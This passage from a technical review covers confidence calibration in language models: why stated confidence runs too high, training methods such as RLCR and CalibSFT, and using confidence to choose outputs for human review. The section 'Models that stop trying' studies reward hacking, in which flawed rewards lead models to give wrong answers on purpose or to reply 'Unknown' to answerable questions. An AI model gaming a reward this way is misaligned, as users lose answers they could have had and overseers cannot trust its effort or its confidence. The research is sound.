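Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' own decisions about whether to answer and applied the correct threshold to their stated confidence. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, this raised GPT-5-mini's average score, scaled by the penalty, from −0.54 to −0.09 for penalties of 10 or more. The other nine models' scores also improved, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the confidences were useful. But all ten scores were still negative, and a model that always abstained would have scored zero. The threshold helped mostly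 by making the models answer less often, and too many of the answers that passed it were wrong.

### Why stated confidence is too high

The most common explanation for overconfidence is preference training, in which a chatbot learns from a reward model trained on people's choices between answers. These people often can't check the facts, so they may prefer the answer that sounds more certain. If they do, the reward model will score certain-sounding answers higher, and the chatbot will learn to sound certain whether or not it is right.

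Some evidence supports each step. Leng and colleagues, cited by Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, found that reward models often favour highly confident responses whether or not they are correct. The review *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) describes a study in which reward models gave hedged statements negative scores and rated plain statements above emphatic ones, so they may penalise doubt more than they reward emphasis. However, the same review describes another study in which preference training improved the calibration of stated numbers but worsened that of token probabilities.

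Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared six open models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots. When asked for a percentage for each of the four answer options, the models were already poorly calibrated before this training, with an average ECE of 0.39. After it, the average was 0.61 when the models were prompted in the usual chat format. Without that format, it was 0.55, so the format explains only a small part of the increase. The comparison does not isolate the effect of preference training, because the chatbots had also gone through supervised fine-tuning.

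They also found that models state more confidence in an answer when it appears to be their own. They placed the same answer in either the model's or the user's part of the conversation, then asked the model how likely it was to be correct. On average, confidence was 18 percentage points higher for the model's "own" answer when the model replied with a percentage, and 27 points higher when it replied with a label. For percentage replies, the difference ranged from less than 2 points for the largest Llama model to 35 points for the larger Qwen3 model.

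Presenting the answer as the user's therefore reduces overconfidence without any training. But three quarters of the options in this test were wrong, so lowering confidence in every option would improve the ECE. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not use a ranking measure such as AUROC in this comparison, so the lower confidence may be no more useful for identifying mistakes.

Another possible cause is the text that models learn from. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* argues that models partly repeat numbers common in their training data, citing the frequency of stated percentages. This might help explain why models can express uncertainty worse in numbers than in words. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) gave a model scenarios in which it should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it used words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when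 it gave a number.

In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that produce high stated confidence. They took questions that two small models had answered wrongly with high confidence, replaced the wrong answer with the right one, and traced which internal components changed the stated confidence. A small number of components, mostly in the middle and later layers, had most of the effect. Adjusting the ten most important ones reduced the ECE on one set of factual questions from 0.492 to 0.111 for a Qwen model and from 0.570 to about 0.02 for a Llama model.

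This is good evidence about where the overconfidence arises, but not about why training produced it. A lower ECE also doesn't mean that the confidence became more informative. For the Llama model, a slightly stronger adjustment lowered the ECE from 0.063 to 0.020 but raised the Brier score from 0.146 to 0.161. If the calibration improved and the Brier score still got worse, the resolution must have fallen. The stronger adjustment probably moved the confidences closer to the average accuracy and made right and wrong answers harder to tell apart.

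### "Fairly certain"

People seldom ask a chatbot for a percentage, and are more likely to see phrases such as "probably" or "I am fairly certain". Such a phrase could be useful even if a model uses it differently from people, as long as the model's accuracy is always about the same when it uses the phrase. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*, measured this for seven models and seven sets of questions. On one set, GPT-4o used "fairly certain" 31 times and was right 20 times, an accuracy of about 65%.

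These accuracies predicted correctness well on new questions from the same set, with an average ECE of 0.08, compared with 0.17 for stated percentages. On other sets, the ECE of the phrases rose to 0.18. The accuracy of answers given with a particular phrase depended mostly on the difficulty of the questions, so "fairly certain" answers were right more often on an easy set than on a hard one.

Even the ranking of phrases by accuracy changed between sets of questions, with an average correlation of only 0.21. Some of this variation is chance, since an accuracy based on 31 answers is uncertain by about 17 percentage points. But the average was still 0.21 when Liu and colleagues included only phrases that a model had used at least 100 times. More accurate models were more consistent, and all the models in the study date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

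Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, used a small model trained on human ratings to convert hedged answers into numbers. They tested several chatbots on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, and also tried telling them to hedge when uncertain. The AUROCs for two of the chatbots were:

| Model | Words, no instruction | Words, told to hedge | Stated number |
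|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.616 | 0.818 | 0.492 |
| GPT-5 | 0.504 | 0.528 | 0.723 |

Expressing confidence in words worked much better than using numbers for Claude Sonnet 4, and much worse for GPT-5. Part of Claude's gain may come from refusing to answer more often, because Tao and colleagues counted a refusal as zero confidence. Their conversion of words to numbers also depends on how an average reader interprets the words. They note that one person could reasonably take a sentence such as "I believe the answer is apple" to mean 30% confidence, and another 70%.

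## Training language models to state calibrated confidence

Language models that haven't been trained to state their confidence usually overstate it and rarely vary it, and changing the prompt only partly helps. Researchers have therefore begun to train models to state calibrated confidence. As with σ, the data contain no correct values to learn from. Some methods score the stated confidence directly against whether the answer is correct. Others first estimate a suitable confidence for each answer, then train the model to state it.

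### Scoring the confidence tokens

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, score against the outcome in a form of supervised fine-tuning. The model answers a question and then states a confidence from 0 to 100. Before it picks a number, it assigns a probability to each of the 101 candidates. If qᵢ is the probability of stating the number i, and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

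Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)²

This is the average Brier score the model would get by sampling its number from those probabilities. If the answer is wrong and the model gives a probability of 0.6 to "90" and 0.4 to "20", the loss is 0.6 × 0.81 + 0.4 × 0.04, or about 0.50. Training then lowers the loss by shifting probability towards smaller numbers.

If answers of this kind are right with probability p, the expected loss is

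p(1 − p) + Σ qᵢ (i/100 − p)²

Only the second term depends on the confidence. That term is smallest when the model puts all the probability on the number closest to p, so a model that is right two times in three should always state 67.

Ordinary fine-tuning would not teach a model to state calibrated confidence. It only raises the probability of one target token, so if the target is 70, stating 69 is as bad as stating 5. With targets of 100 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, a model that is right about two times in three would learn to state 100 that often and 0 the rest of the time.

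Li and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several articles. They needed only 2,000 examples and four minutes on four graphics processors. The figures for new subjects below are averages over four other sets of questions, which cover trivia, school maths, reasoning and common misconceptions:

| Model | ECE, HotpotQA | ECE, new subjects | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, new subjects |
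|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.480 → 0.041 | 0.226 → 0.125 | 0.688 → 0.738 | 0.568 → 0.658 |
| Qwen | 0.631 → 0.421 | 0.315 → 0.254 | 0.686 → 0.718 | 0.598 → 0.678 |
| Ministral | 0.677 → 0.103 | 0.380 → 0.210 | 0.520 → 0.791 | 0.522 → 0.654 |

Both calibration and ranking improved for every model, and part of the gain carried over to new subjects. But with an AUROC of about 0.66, a wrong answer still gets higher confidence than a right one in roughly a third of pairs. Qwen remained badly overconfident even on new HotpotQA questions, the same kind it had trained on.

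The trained Llama model could also rate answers from GPT-4o, a commercial model that outsiders can't train in this way. The Llama model's ratings had an average AUROC of 0.628, compared with 0.595 for GPT-4o's own.

### Teaching a model its own success rate

Constructed targets usually require more work. Earlier methods estimated them from a model's accuracy on similar questions, from agreement among its answers, or from another model's judgement. Li and colleagues report that one of these methods, SaySelf, used 90,000 questions and sampled 100 answers to each.

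*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) tried a smaller, preregistered version in April 2026 on Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters. The model answered each of 2,000 trivia questions ten times, and the target confidence ranged from 5% if no answer was right to 95% if all ten were. Cacioli calls this signal self-consistency, but it counts right answers rather than matching ones, so calculating it requires the answer key. The signal's reported AUROC of 0.999 is therefore not a realistic standard for comparison.

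The plan was to keep only questions whose most common answer was right, to avoid teaching the model wrong answers. That left 1,107 questions, nearly all with high confidence targets, so the model had almost no examples of low confidence to learn from. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509 and its accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. Under the registered rules, the project should have stopped there.

In an unplanned follow-up, Cacioli removed the filter and trained on all 2,000 questions. The AUROC rose to 0.774. A control model trained with the same targets shuffled among the questions reached only 0.501, so the improvement depended on matching each target to its question. But the model trained on the unshuffled targets almost always stated either 5% or 95%. It was right 22% of the time at 5% and 77% of the time at 95%, so the two values were too extreme by about 17 and 18 points, respectively.

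Ordinary fine-tuning probably explains this result. About 85% of the targets were at one end of the scale or the other. A model that always outputs the most probable number will then output 95% even if it assigns that number only a 60% probability.

Accuracy again fell, to 49.7%. Training on wrong answers can't fully explain the drop, because accuracy fell just as much in the filtered version. On multiple-choice questions from other subjects, the AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy on those questions rose from 54% to 77%, but the answer format also changed, and the cause is unclear. A simple probe on the original model's hidden states had an AUROC of 0.805 for trivia, better than the fine-tuned model's confidence, and didn't change the model's answers.

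More finely graded targets can work better. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) sampled several answers to each question and measured how widely their meanings varied. They converted this measure into a probability of error using a curve fitted to held-out questions. They then used reinforcement learning to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to state that probability. The reward fell as the absolute difference between the stated probability and the target grew. Each question had a fixed target, so the model got the highest reward by stating that target. If the targets had been 0-or-1 outcomes, the same reward would have encouraged exaggeration.

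They compared this reward with one based on the Brier score:

| Reward | ECE, trivia | AUROC, trivia | ECE, school maths | AUROC, school maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.157 | 0.834 | 0.333 | 0.669 |
| Constructed target | 0.072 | 0.815 | 0.032 | 0.667 |

Neither model had trained on maths. The constructed targets gave much better calibration on maths but no better ranking. This result comes from one model and one new subject. With such weak ranking, an ECE of 0.032 mostly means that the average confidence was close to the accuracy, and the two might be further apart on harder maths.

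### What training on correctness does to confidence

Most reasoning models go through reinforcement learning with a simpler reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, regardless of the model's confidence. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that such training inherently makes models overconfident, but experimental results are more mixed.

Three studies measured stated confidence before and after this training. Damani, Puri and colleagues (*Beyond Binary Rewards*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on either HotpotQA or maths. Wang, Luo and colleagues (*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, 2026) and Ni, Bi and colleagues (*Shared Experience, Separate Learning*, 2026) both trained the newer Qwen3-8B on maths.

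| Study and training subject | Tested on | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Same subject | 0.53 → 0.37 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| | New subjects | 0.40 → 0.46 | 0.54 → 0.50 |
| Damani and colleagues, maths | Same subject | 0.39 → 0.26 | 0.56 → 0.47 |
| | New subjects | 0.45 → 0.49 | 0.53 → 0.52 |
| Wang and colleagues, maths | Same subject | 0.34 → 0.32 | 0.72 → 0.73 |
| | New subjects | 0.47 → 0.52 | 0.66 → 0.64 |
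| Ni and colleagues, maths | Same subject | 0.51 → 0.34 | 0.63 → 0.72 |
| | New subjects | 0.64 → 0.61 | 0.58 → 0.61 |

The ECE fell every time on the subject used for training, but mainly because the models became more accurate. In the study by Ni and colleagues, average confidence fell only from 98.3% to 97.4%, while accuracy rose from 47.3% to 60.2%. After training on HotpotQA, Damani and colleagues' model answered 63% of the questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.37, the same as a model with that accuracy that always stated 100% confidence.

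On new subjects, accuracy rose little or not at all, and the ECE worsened in three of the four comparisons. Ranking improved in the study by Ni and colleagues and generally got slightly worse in the other two studies. Training on correctness therefore doesn't always make confidence less informative, but it leaves confidence far too high.

Damani and colleagues cite earlier work by Mei and colleagues, which found that deeper reasoning can make models more overconfident, but that reflecting on their reasoning can improve their calibration.

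### A reward for the answer and the confidence

Damani and colleagues propose a small change to the reward, called reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model states a confidence c with its answer and receives

y − (c − y)²

where y is again 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is the usual reward for correctness minus the Brier score. A right answer with 90% confidence earns 0.99 and a wrong one earns −0.81.

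It isn't obvious that this is safe. A model could get a perfect Brier score by giving an answer it knows to be wrong, with a confidence of 0. To see whether that would pay, let p be the probability that an answer is right. The expected reward is

p − [(c − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (c − p)²

The expected reward is highest when the stated confidence c equals p, the probability that the answer is correct, and it is then p². Since p² rises with p, the model maximizes its expected reward by giving its most probable answer and stating that answer's true probability. With confidence set this way, even an answer with only a 20% chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.04, compared with zero for a deliberately wrong answer.

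The logarithmic score doesn't have this property, although it is also proper. If we add it to the reward for correctness, the best expected reward is

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.2 this is about −0.30. A deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of 0 earns 0, so the model does better by not trying. The table gives the best expected reward for several schemes:

| Reward | p = 0.2 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.8 | Deliberately wrong, confidence 0 |
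|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness minus Brier score (RLCR) | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | −0.12 | 0 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Correctness plus logarithmic score | −0.30 | −0.19 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Minus the Brier score alone | −0.16 | −0.25 | −0.16 | 0 |

With the logarithmic score, an honest attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above about 65%. With the Brier score alone, it is worthwhile only if the model is certain.

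### Models that stop trying

Tan, Lin and colleagues worked out which rewards have this flaw in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (July 2026). Let p be the probability that an answer is right, f(c) the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. If stating confidence p always maximizes the expected reward, that maximum changes with p at the rate f(p) − g(p). An answer that is more likely to be right therefore never has a lower maximum expected reward, as long as f(c) is at least g(c) at every level of confidence.

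For proper rewards, the difference f − g between the rewards for right and wrong answers never decreases as confidence rises. So if a right answer gets at least as much reward as a wrong one at the lowest confidence, it does at every confidence. RLCR meets this condition with no margin, because right and wrong answers both get 0 at a confidence of 0. Doubling the Brier penalty violates it, because a right answer at a confidence of 0 then gets −1 while a wrong one gets 0. The logarithmic score also violates it, because the penalty for a right answer at a confidence of 0 is infinite.

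RLCR's reward equals the average score on a quiz based on a scheme by Kalai and colleagues. A right answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses enough points that answering is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above a threshold t. The quizmaster draws t at random with density 2(1 − t), so lower thresholds are more likely, and counts the model's answer only if its stated confidence is at least t. Understating confidence loses points on questions worth answering, and overstating it makes the model answer when the penalty is too high for its chance of being right.

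Tan and colleagues tested the theory by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with different rewards. One test used a version of HotpotQA from which they had removed some of the source paragraphs, so that many questions became harder. Accuracy was:

| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness minus twice the Brier score | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
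| Correctness plus logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Minus the Brier score alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The flawed rewards did the most relative damage on hard questions, as the theory predicts. Some of the models learned to reply "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. A user might prefer that to a bad guess, but these models also replied "Unknown" to many questions they could have answered.

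The flaw doesn't always cause harm in practice. Doubling the Brier score had almost no effect on accuracy on one set of maths problems, even the hard ones, but reduced it to almost zero on a harder set. Passing the test doesn't guarantee good results either. A model trained with one reward that Tan and colleagues proved safe solved 33% of the easier problems in that harder set, compared with 53% for a model trained on correctness alone. That reward's penalty for a confident mistake has no limit, which may have made training less stable.

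The logarithmic score can be nearly harmless if its weight is small enough and confidence is kept slightly away from 0 and 1. Tan and colleagues also designed safe rewards that penalise overstatement more than understatement, or the reverse. The models' average confidence mostly shifted in the intended direction, so these rewards could be useful where one kind of mistake is worse than the other.

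### RLCR's results

Damani and colleagues trained their model on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. They removed both relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and one from another third. Besides using the new reward, they asked the model to analyze its uncertainty in writing before stating its confidence. They compared RLCR with training a second language model of the same size as a classifier to judge the first one's answers. To test performance on new subjects, they used six other sets of questions.

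| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, new subjects | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness only, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by about one point. The model's stated confidence also got better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones, though the average probability of the answer's tokens ranked them slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.72. On new subjects the ranking held up well, but the calibration error was still large, with an ECE of 0.21.

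Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. Without the analysis, the RLCR model's ECE on HotpotQA was 0.09. Adding the analysis to the model trained only on correctness lowered its ECE from 0.37 to 0.34.

RLCR did less well on maths. It lowered the ECE from 0.26 to 0.10, but the classifier matched that and had a much better AUROC, 0.78 against 0.67. A short round of supervised fine-tuning before RLCR, on uncertainty analyses from a stronger model, raised RLCR's AUROC to 0.78 too, but lowered accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%. Damani and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning made the model lose some of its earlier knowledge.

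### Betting on a fixed answer

Another way to prevent deliberate mistakes is to leave the answer out of the training. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2025), in *Rewarding Doubt*, a paper that some later work cites under the name of Stangel, one of its authors, have the model answer first. They then treat the answer as fixed and train only the confidence. The reward works like a bet:

ln c for a right answer, ln(1 − c) for a wrong one

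The model's reward is the logarithmic score of its stated confidence. High confidence increases the reward if the answer is right and reduces it much more if the answer is wrong. With this score, the model gets the highest expected reward by stating the true probability that the answer is right. It can't improve its reward by changing the answer, because the answer is already part of the prompt. The model states its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and the training program treats 0 and 10 as probabilities slightly above 0 and slightly below 1 to avoid infinite penalties.

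On TriviaQA, this training reduced the ECE of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 0.346 to 0.023 and raised its AUROC from 0.586 to 0.859. Accuracy stayed at 63.1%. Self-consistency, which needs several answers per question, had a lower AUROC of 0.821. Training took seven days on a single GPU.

Bani-Harouni and colleagues also tested four other models and compared the betting method with a trained probe. The probe had a lower ECE for all five models, but the betting method ranked answers better for four of them. The betting method also generalized better to new subjects. Training on trivia raised the Llama model's AUROC on medical exam questions from 0.508 to 0.665, compared with 0.551 for the probe, and lowered its ECE from 0.448 to 0.115. On common-sense questions, its AUROC rose from 0.543 to 0.639, but its ECE hardly changed, at about 0.29.

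Training a model's confidence in a fixed answer can't improve the answer, so developers have to do that separately. *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that diagnoses four abdominal diseases and can order medical tests. Its training alternates between the diagnosis, the confidence in it and the choice of the next test, which was more stable than training all three at once. The system uses its stated confidence when deciding whether to order another test.

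### Separating the answer from the confidence

RLCR trains the answer and the confidence together, so a poor confidence estimate can penalize a right answer. Suppose a model answers a question correctly several times, stating 90% confidence in most of the answers and 30% in one. RLCR gives each 90% answer a reward of 0.99 and the 30% answer a reward of 0.51. GRPO, the algorithm RLCR uses, compares these rewards and applies the result to every token, so it will make the reasoning behind the 30% answer less likely even though only the stated confidence was wrong.

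*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* describes DCPO, a training method that scores the reasoning and answer tokens on correctness and the confidence tokens on calibration. The same network produces both sets of tokens, so training on one can still affect the other.

In work published in September 2026, Ni and colleagues go further and train a separate small network, the companion, to predict from the language model's hidden states whether its answer is right. They train the language model only on correctness, and use the answers it produces during training to train the companion, minimizing the squared difference between the companion's prediction and the outcome. Like the critic in CARE-PPO, the companion is a loss predictor, but it is far smaller and adds only 0.2 milliseconds per answer.

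On five sets of maths problems, the averages were:

| Training | Source of confidence | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | Stated | 60.2% | 0.339 | 0.723 |
| RLCR | Stated | 53.9% | 0.105 | 0.857 |
| DCPO | Stated | 58.8% | 0.139 | 0.831 |
| Correctness only | Companion | 63.8% | 0.096 | 0.896 |

Ni and colleagues emphasise that RLCR and DCPO ended 9.9 and 5.0 points less accurate than the model with the companion. But the first and last rows show the same trained model, which was 3.6 points less accurate when it also had to state its confidence, so the loss from the training itself is closer to 6 points for RLCR and 1 point for DCPO. Four of the five sets also contain only 30 to 45 problems each.

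Wang and colleagues used the same base model and the same collection of training problems, and found no loss in accuracy. In their tests, RLCR was 65.3% accurate on maths, compared with 64.2% for training on correctness alone. Any loss in accuracy seems to depend on details of the training.

The companion also did well when it was moved from maths to factual questions, with an AUROC of 0.726, compared with 0.666 for RLCR and 0.624 for DCPO. This conflicts with the earlier studies, in which a separate probe or classifier did worse on new subjects than trained confidence did. Ni and colleagues think their companion benefits from being trained on the language model's mistakes from every stage of that model's training. That may be part of the reason, since a version trained only on answers from the finished model had an AUROC of at most 0.667.

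On factual questions, another version of the companion had the lowest ECE, 0.104, compared with 0.354 for RLCR. Its target for a right answer was the share of sampled answers to that question that were right, and its target for a wrong answer was 0. These targets are too low on average. If a model answers a question correctly 70% of the time, the average target is 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, rather than 0.7. On unfamiliar subjects, where confidence is usually too high, this bias could lower the ECE without making the companion any better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

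Like CARE-PPO's critic, the companion is out of reach for users of most commercial models, and a developer has to display its estimate separately.

### Confidence values that the model never tries

Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs that the model produces. Wang and colleagues sampled ten answers per maths problem from three open models and found that the models stated a confidence below 50% for fewer than 5% of the answers. Even for wrong answers, they usually stated one of a few high values.

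This slows learning, as a simplified case shows. Suppose an answer has a 30% chance of being right, and the model states either 95% or 30%. If πᵢ is the probability of stating value i, uᵢ its expected reward, and ū the average reward over both values, the learning signal for value i is

πᵢ (uᵢ − ū)

If a model is right 30% of the time and its reward is minus the Brier score, stating 95% confidence gives an average reward of −0.63, while stating 30% gives −0.21. If the model states 30% half the time and 95% otherwise, the training signal favouring 30% is 0.106. If it states 30% only 1% of the time, the signal is 0.004, about 25 times weaker. At that rate, a batch of eight answers will usually contain none that state 30%.

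When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR, its ECE fell but its AUROC did not improve. The model's stated confidence mostly moved between a few common values, which corrected the average but did little to separate right answers from wrong ones. Its success rate was 39.1% lower on a harder set of maths problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The model answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for each answer is halfway between the share of right answers to that question and 1 if the answer is right, or 0 if it is wrong. For a question that the model gets right 60% of the time, right answers get a target of 0.8 and wrong ones 0.3. The average target is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, which equals the model's accuracy, so these targets avoid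 the bias in the companion's targets.

About 61% of the targets were exactly 0 or 1, so Wang and colleagues selected equal numbers of examples for every target value. The model learns what confidence to state from all the selected answers, but learns the reasoning only from the correct ones. This avoids the problem in Cacioli's original plan, which threw out the examples of low confidence along with the wrong answers.

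They tested CalibSFT with five reinforcement learning methods. These are the results for three of them, again with Qwen3-8B trained on maths:

| Training | Accuracy, maths | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, new subjects | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 64.2% | 0.315 | 0.732 | 43.9% | 0.515 | 0.642 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% | 0.142 | 0.799 | 46.4% | 0.255 | 0.612 |
| RLCR | 65.3% | 0.145 | 0.824 | 44.0% | 0.312 | 0.694 |
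| RLCR after CalibSFT | 67.2% | 0.086 | 0.863 | 45.7% | 0.182 | 0.713 |
| Betting reward | 65.6% | 0.169 | 0.811 | 43.7% | 0.240 | 0.699 |
| Betting reward after CalibSFT | 67.6% | 0.143 | 0.870 | 45.6% | 0.189 | 0.739 |
| DCPO | 64.7% | 0.122 | 0.782 | 44.0% | 0.324 | 0.681 |
| DCPO after CalibSFT | 64.8% | 0.104 | 0.851 | 44.8% | 0.173 | 0.728 |

CalibSFT improved calibration and ranking for all five methods, on both maths and new subjects, without reducing accuracy. CalibSFT alone had an AUROC of 0.612 on new subjects, below the untrained model's 0.657, so reinforcement learning was still necessary. CalibSFT also helped a smaller Gemma model, which Wang and colleagues trained only with RLCR.

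Stated confidence is still poor on new subjects, however. After RLCR alone, the average Brier score there was 0.311, worse than the roughly 0.246 that a model with the same accuracy would have scored by stating 44% for every answer. With CalibSFT first, RLCR scored 0.232, only slightly better than the 0.248 for a constant 46%. Unlike a well-chosen constant, the trained model's confidence doesn't require anyone to know its accuracy on the new subject beforehand, and it helps to rank the answers. But most of the gain over plain RLCR on new subjects came from a more realistic average level of confidence, with only a small improvement in telling right answers from wrong ones.

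## Using confidence to decide which outputs people check

Triage means using an uncertainty signal to choose which outputs a person reviews. The signal can be less reliable than it would need to be if nobody reviewed any outputs, because a person checks the doubtful ones. But nobody checks the rest, so the errors that matter most are the ones the model makes with high confidence.

### When a review is worth its cost

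Suppose a review takes 2 minutes and always finds an error if there is one, while an error that slips through costs 40 minutes later. If the confidence c is calibrated, leaving an output unreviewed costs (1 − c) × 40 minutes on average. With r for the cost of a review and L for the cost of an unreviewed error, a review is worthwhile when

(1 − c)L > r, or c < 1 − r/L

If a review takes 2 minutes and an unreviewed error wastes 40, the confidence threshold for skipping review is 1 − 2/40, or 0.95. At 90% confidence, the expected loss without review is 4 minutes, so the review saves time on average. At 97%, the expected loss is 1.2 minutes, which is less than the review would take.

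This rule needs calibrated confidence. If a model's stated confidence is 97% for outputs that are right only 90% of the time, people following the rule review none of them and lose an average of 4 minutes per output instead of 2. If the model is underconfident, they spend time reviewing outputs they should have skipped.

When errors waste a lot of time, the threshold rises to a level that few models can support. If an error wastes 400 minutes, the threshold is 0.995. To use that threshold, a model's confidence must distinguish outputs that are wrong once in 100 times from those that are wrong once in 1,000.

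If reviewers catch only a share d of the errors in the outputs they review, the threshold falls to 1 − r/(dL). A reviewer who catches half the errors should review only outputs with confidence below 0.90, because each review is worth half as much as it would be if the reviewer caught every error.

### A fixed number of reviews

Staff time often limits the number of reviews, so the reviewer starts with the least confident outputs and stops when time runs out. Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Auditing the Judge* that this kind of review needs only a good ranking. Rescaling every confidence to between 90% and 99% without changing their order would ruin the threshold rule but would not change which outputs the reviewer sees.

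Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and there is time to review 200:

| Outputs reviewed | Errors caught | Errors left | Accuracy of unreviewed outputs | Total cost (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 90% | 4,000 |
| 200 at random | 20 | 80 | 90% | 3,600 |
| 200 by a good ranking | 80 | 20 | 97.5% | 1,200 |
| 200 by a perfect ranking | 100 | 0 | 100% | 400 |
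| All 1,000 | 100 | 0 | – | 2,000 |

Random review corrects some of the 200 outputs but leaves the other 800 as unreliable as before. With these costs, it is also worse than reviewing everything. The good ranking does better than both, and the 800 outputs it leaves unreviewed have an error rate of 2.5%, below the 5% at which a review becomes worth its cost.

Gulati and Wunder give a formula for the error rate among the unreviewed outputs. If e is the overall error rate, b the share of outputs reviewed and R the share of errors caught, it is

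e(1 − R) / (1 − b)

which for the good ranking is 0.1 × 0.2 / 0.8, or 2.5%. The share of errors caught means little without the share reviewed, since random review of 20% of the outputs catches 20% of the errors.

They also prove that AUROC reflects the average share of errors caught over all possible budgets, from reviewing nothing to reviewing everything. It therefore gives a budget of 80% as much weight as one of 5%, although few organisations could review 80% of their outputs. In tests on maths problems, they compared two scores for an answer: the probability a model gave to "yes" when asked whether the answer was right, and the output of a probe on the model's internal values. For one model, the difference in AUROC was not statistically significant, but with 5% of answers reviewed, the probe caught 9.3 percentage points more of the errors. For anyone with a fixed budget, the share of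 errors caught at that budget is therefore a more useful measure than AUROC.

### A score for the decision itself

The harm from a wrong answer may vary widely among people who use the same model, so a general comparison of models can't rely on one confidence threshold. In *BAS*, Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026) propose the Behavioral Alignment Score (BAS), which averages a model's points over all thresholds. A user with threshold t accepts an answer if its confidence is at least t. An accepted right answer earns 1 point, an accepted wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, and a rejected answer earns 0.

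For a threshold of 0.95, the loss is 19 points. This matches the costs above, where accepting a right output saves a 2-minute review and accepting a wrong one costs 38 minutes more than reviewing it. If every threshold between 0 and 1 is equally likely, the average score for an answer with confidence c is

c if it is right, and c + ln(1 − c) if it is wrong

At 90% confidence, a right answer scores 0.90 and a wrong one −1.40. At 99%, a wrong answer scores −3.62. If the stated confidence is c and the true probability of being right is p, the expected score is c + (1 − p) ln(1 − c). This is highest when c equals p, so BAS is a proper score. The same quiz underlies BAS and RLCR's reward, but in BAS high thresholds are as likely as low ones, so it penalizes confident mistakes much more.

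A model that always states a confidence of 0 gets a BAS of 0, since users would reject everything. Wu and colleagues tested twelve models, all since replaced by newer ones. Every model scored above 0 on multiple-choice medical exam questions, but on SimpleQA, the set of difficult factual questions, the scores ranged from −0.48 to −3.86. On average across all thresholds, users who relied on the confidences stated on SimpleQA would have done worse than users who accepted nothing.

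BAS can distinguish models that score similarly on other measures. On SimpleQA, Llama 3.3 and Mistral Medium had almost the same ECE (0.681 and 0.688) and area under the risk–coverage curve (0.75 and 0.74), but their BAS was −2.97 and −1.26. More of Llama's wrong answers than Mistral's had a stated confidence close to 100%.

Wu and colleagues then recalibrated the confidences with isotonic regression, the flexible curve also used to correct σ. Llama's ECE fell to 0.015 and its BAS rose to 0.02, but a model that stated Llama's overall accuracy, about 19%, as its confidence in every answer would also have had a BAS of about 0.02. Recalibration stopped the confidences from being harmful, but they were still not much use for choosing between answers.

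The heavy penalty means that one wrong answer given with near certainty can dominate the score, a drawback that *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (2026) also notes. A wrong answer at 99.99% confidence cancels about nine right answers at 90%. An organisation that knows its costs will learn more from the results at its own threshold than from an average over all thresholds.

### Marking school mathematics

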